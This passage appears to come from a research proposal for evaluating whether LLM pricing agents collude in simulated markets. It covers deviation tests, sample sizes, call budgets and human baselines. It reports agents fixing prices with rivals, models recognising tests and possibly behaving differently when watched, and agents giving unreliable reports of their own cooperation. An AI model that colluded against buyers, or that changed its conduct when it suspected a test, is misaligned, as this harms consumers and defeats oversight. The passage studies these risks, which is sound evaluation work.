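The third set is a positive control, in which researchers instruct the agents to punish price cuts. If the deviation test fails to detect this punishment in groups of six, it could also miss punishment in the main cells.

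### Deviation tests in every cell

In round 50, researchers run the deviation test on two copies of each market. They make a 10 percent cut in one copy and follow both for five rounds.

Researchers need to test how agents respond to price cuts under every combination of group size, observability and horizon, because a factor can change enforcement without changing prices, or the reverse. For example, if researchers hide two agents' prices from each other, the agents might keep charging 1.80 but stop responding to cuts.

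The benchmark for punishment also depends on group size. In a two-firm market near the Nash price, a firm that cares only about current profit lowers its price by 0.42 for each unit that a rival cuts. The figure is 0.08 with four firms and 0.03 with six. A response of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of punishment in a group of six, though unremarkable with only two firms.

Hiding prices should also weaken enforcement more in larger groups, because a firm can then detect a rival's price cut only through its own sales, which fall less when there are more firms. When one firm cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.62, each rival's sales fall by 30 percent in a two-firm market but by only 14 percent in a six-firm market.

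The tests are just as necessary when agents can talk, because proposals to cooperate are not evidence of a working cartel. In Tran and Yu's trading market, pairs of Qwen3-8B agents could send one message per period. About 80 percent of the messages sent in periods when there was something to gain from trading proposed acting together. But none of the messages that Tran and Yu classified threatened to punish a rival, and the agents didn't respond when researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively.

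### Several models, and people

Researchers should run the whole evaluation on at least three models from different developers. One should have open weights so that researchers can fix the random seeds in the deviation tests. They should also test mixed groups of two, four and six agents, with half the agents in each group running one model and half running another.

Three models are enough to show that a result isn't peculiar to one of them, but too few to estimate how language models behave in general.

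People should play the same market, with the same profit table and questions about the rules. At 30 seconds a decision, the limit that Hanaki and Masiliūnas used, 60 rounds take half an hour. All 26 cells would require 2,400 participants and cost about £33,000 at Fonseca and Normann's average payment. The standard condition alone would require 375 participants, about as many as in some of the larger experiments covered earlier, and cost about £5,000. I would start with that condition and the one with messages, where the human predictions are clearest.

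Researchers can't copy a market of human participants. They could instead run many markets, tell one participant in half of them to cut the price in round 51, and compare the two halves. This gives a noisier estimate than comparing copies of the same market, because the markets already differed before the cut.

### How many markets does each cell need?

The market is the unit of analysis. Agents in the same market react to one another, and each price depends on earlier ones, so extra agents and rounds don't provide independent evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each independent run to one number. Here that number is the average price index over rounds 31 to 50 or, for comparisons of ending rules, the index in round 60.

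Treating prices from the same market as independent would make the results look far too precise. For example, 25 markets of four agents produce 2,000 prices over 20 rounds. If prices barely vary within each market, the standard error would be about nine times too small.

The same problem affects deviation tests. Tran and Yu ran three tests of each kind in each of their eight GPT-5.2 markets. When they counted markets instead of tests, they could still show that rivals responded to a visible 10 percent price cut by lowering their own prices more than their immediate interest required, but they could no longer show this for the cuts that would earn the deviator the most in one round.

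The number of markets needed depends on how small a difference researchers want to detect. They should choose that difference first, because almost any difference in a simulation becomes statistically significant after enough runs (*When is Enough Enough?*, 2026). A difference of 0.2 on the price index is a reasonable target. It is about half the fall that most human experiments found from two firms to four, and it amounts to 9 cents in a two-firm market.

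Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the index between markets and $d$ the difference to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level, each cell needs

$$m=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

markets. With $s=0.25$ and $d=0.2$, this comes to about 25.

An evaluation needs more markets to test whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether messages raise prices more with four firms than with two. This test compares four cells instead of two, which doubles the variance of the estimate, so each cell needs about 49 markets.

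| Markets per cell | Smallest detectable difference between two cells | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 49 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Published experiments cover most of the range in this table. *COOP²* (2026) reports five runs of agent teams in each of 36 settings. Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets per condition with their main model. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), which also varied four factors, used 50 runs per condition after a power analysis.

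Researchers can get more statistical power from 25 markets per cell by pooling cells. If they compare groups of two and three with groups of four and six, each side has 50 markets, enough to detect an interaction of 0.2. However, pooling hides any difference between groups of two and three, where collusion among people often drops most. Correcting for four main comparisons, one per factor, would raise the number of markets needed per cell from 25 to 35.

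### The assumed spread could be badly wrong

The standard deviation of 0.25 is a guess, and the true value depends heavily on the model. Prices in Keppo and colleagues' two-firm markets had a standard deviation of 0.027, or 0.06 on the price index. With that little variation, a few markets would be enough.

GPT-5.2 would need far more markets per cell. The index in Tran and Yu's eight markets ranged from 0.19 to 2.41, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so detecting a difference of 0.2 would take almost 300 markets per cell. Much of this spread comes from prices above the monopoly level. If researchers count any index above 1 as 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and they need only about 48 markets per cell. They should also report the uncapped index, because buyers still pay the higher prices.

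Researchers should therefore do a pilot before the main run. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion and coercion between agents, uses the variances from an early pilot to simulate which effects the full study could detect at different levels of pooling. Researchers should also publish their predictions before the main run, as *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) does for an experiment on communication between sellers.

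Researchers can answer some questions with fewer markets by copying a market partway through and changing one condition in one of the copies. Cahyono, for example, could save each market after 50 rounds, then continue it once with prices visible and once with prices hidden. If the outcomes in the two copies have a correlation of 0.8, this takes only about a fifth as many markets as comparing separate ones. But it tests whether hiding prices breaks up existing collusion, and established habits might survive a change that would have prevented collusion at the start. Researchers can therefore add copied markets to the main cells, but they still need to run those cells.

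### Counting the model calls

An agent needs one call per round, or three when it also sends two messages. Markets with a 0.95 chance of each further round last 79 rounds on average, and the others last about 60. The table gives the number of calls for one model.

| Part of the evaluation | Cells | Markets per cell | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cells | 26 | 25 | 258,000 |
| Deviation tests in the main cells | – | – | 35,000 |
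| Constant incentives (3, 4 and 6 firms) | 3 | 25 | 29,000 |
| New rivals every round | 4 | 10 pools of 12 agents | 29,000 |
| Agents told to punish | 4 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Agents told that this is a test | 3 | 25 | 40,000 |
| Total | | | 396,000 |

Running all 72 cells would take about 897,000 calls, not counting deviation tests. Testing three models and their mixtures would bring the proposed evaluation to about 1.3 million calls.

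Tran and Yu spent \$109 on their GPT-5.2 pricing experiments, which included 2,800 calls in the ordinary markets plus the deviation tests. At that price, which is at most 4 cents a call, the whole evaluation would cost roughly \$50,000. Newer models could cost more or less, and larger groups need longer prompts. Time should be manageable because the markets can run in parallel. Keppo and colleagues needed 48 to 72 hours for a single run of 1,000 rounds on their own hardware, but the markets in this evaluation are less than a tenth as long.

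Sixty rounds may be too few for some models, since two of the GPT-5.2 markets were still changing after 100. Researchers should run a few markets in the standard condition for 300 rounds to see whether the results hold.

### What would separate people's reasons from a model's habits?

An agent can show the same pattern as people for a different reason. The table compares the prediction from human data with a rival prediction for language models.

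| Factor | Prediction from people | Rival prediction for language models | Result that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| More firms | The price index falls by 0.3 to 0.4 between two firms and four | Copies of one model share a default price and keep it at every group size | Single-model groups charge the same price at every size, while mixed groups collude less as they grow |
| Visible prices | Collusion is easier because firms can detect and punish cuts | The last price in the prompt is an anchor | Agents follow the last price they saw even when they meet new rivals every round |
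| Visible profits | Prices fall a little as firms copy the top earner | Agents foresee a price war and don't copy | Prices drift below Nash towards 1.25, or stay where they were |
| Messages | Prices rise at every group size, and the gain is larger with four firms than with two | Some models refuse to fix prices, and copies may coordinate without talking | Messages contain refusals, or agreements on prices that agents also reach without messages |
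| Ending rule | Prices stay high until shortly before a known end | Agents react to words about the future | With a 0.25 chance of another round, prices in round 60 fall by the same amount at every group size |

Evaluators can also check the results for different factors against one another. If the price index falls as groups grow, but deviation tests show no punishment at any group size, the fall can't come from punishment getting harder. If the fall also disappears when incentives are held constant, agents are probably responding to the immediate gain from undercutting.

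If agents instead charge the Nash price from the first round whenever they know which round is last, they may have worked out the textbook argument or just remembered its conclusion. The 0.25 row tests reasoning better because its ceilings depend on this market's demand and are unlikely to appear in any textbook.

Researchers should judge these effects from prices, because agents' reports of their own cooperation can be unreliable. In one *CollabSim* game, agents in groups of nine cooperated less while reporting more confidence.

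### Do agents behave differently when they recognise a test?

A market with round numbers, a fixed set of sellers and no product names doesn't look much like a real job. An agent that suspects a test might avoid price fixing to look well behaved, or it might collude freely because it decides that nobody will be harmed. In a simulated vending market described in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude agreed with a rival to sell bottled water at three dollars and indicated that it knew it was in a simulation. We don't know whether it would have acted differently if it had believed the market was real.

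Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to find out how often they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time when the institute asked it after an interaction, but mentioned them unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time. The earlier Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time when asked and mentioned them unprompted 11.0 percent of the time. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore suggest that awareness fell between the two models, even though identification when asked rose.

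A model's internal activity is also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open models all distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally, but this signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a marker whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict the marker from the model's activity, but none of their methods worked reliably.

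It is easier to measure whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), explicitly telling models that they were being evaluated reduced a bias linked to their own values in almost all of them. The bias nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it misbehave more in some cases. Other work that Donnelly and colleagues review found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers.

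The proposed evaluation includes markets where the prompt states that this is a test of pricing agents. Researchers run these markets in the standard condition with two firms and with four, and in the messaging condition with four. If the statement lowers prices equally in both group sizes, the level of collusion is uncertain, but the measured effect of the number of firms can still be sound.

The bigger danger is that one condition makes agents more suspicious than the others do. A private channel between competitors could easily look like a trap, and agents might then behave better in the conditions meant to measure the effect of communication. If the note changes behavior little in the conditions with messages but a lot in those without, that would suggest the agents with messages had already guessed they were being tested.

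Human participants also know that they are in an experiment, so comparing agents with people removes part of this problem. But people earn real money for colluding, and they haven't been trained on rules about how to behave.

### Do laboratory markets predict deployed ones?

A real seller has many products, changing costs and customers who may complain. Its pricing agent might also need human approval and have legal instructions. Any of these could change the level of prices, so a price index of 0.7 in the logit market shouldn't be read as a forecast for any actual market.

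Effects may carry over to deployment better than levels do, but this isn't guaranteed. Because deployment choices changed their agents' prices so much, Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to examine how a firm deploys its agent, as well as the model and the prompt. A firm or regulator could do this by running the actual agent, with its usual tools and data, in the standard condition and repeating the comparison between two and four firms.

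Obtaining the agents may be the harder part. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that failures can arise between agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls apply. A seller can test its own agent but normally can't copy its competitors' agents. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica of its market, or comparing forced price cuts across similar markets, which gives less precise results.

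There is little field evidence to compare with the laboratory results because, as Keppo and colleagues note, language models began setting prices too recently to produce much public data. They cite a study of older pricing algorithms by Assad and others, in which margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms. The laboratory results with mixed groups might therefore be relevant to real markets, although the algorithms in that study were not language models.

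Richer simulations are an intermediate step. In Andon Labs' vending market, agents manage stock as well as set prices, so researchers can see whether they still collude when they have other work to do. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that agents in the July games began coordinating after learning they would compete on the same busy street.

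Researchers could use the proposed evaluation to predict how agents will rank by the prices they charge in a simulation like this, and publish that ranking before running the simulation. A random guess would get the order of three agents right one time in six, but the order of six agents, such as three models with two prompts each, only one time in 720.
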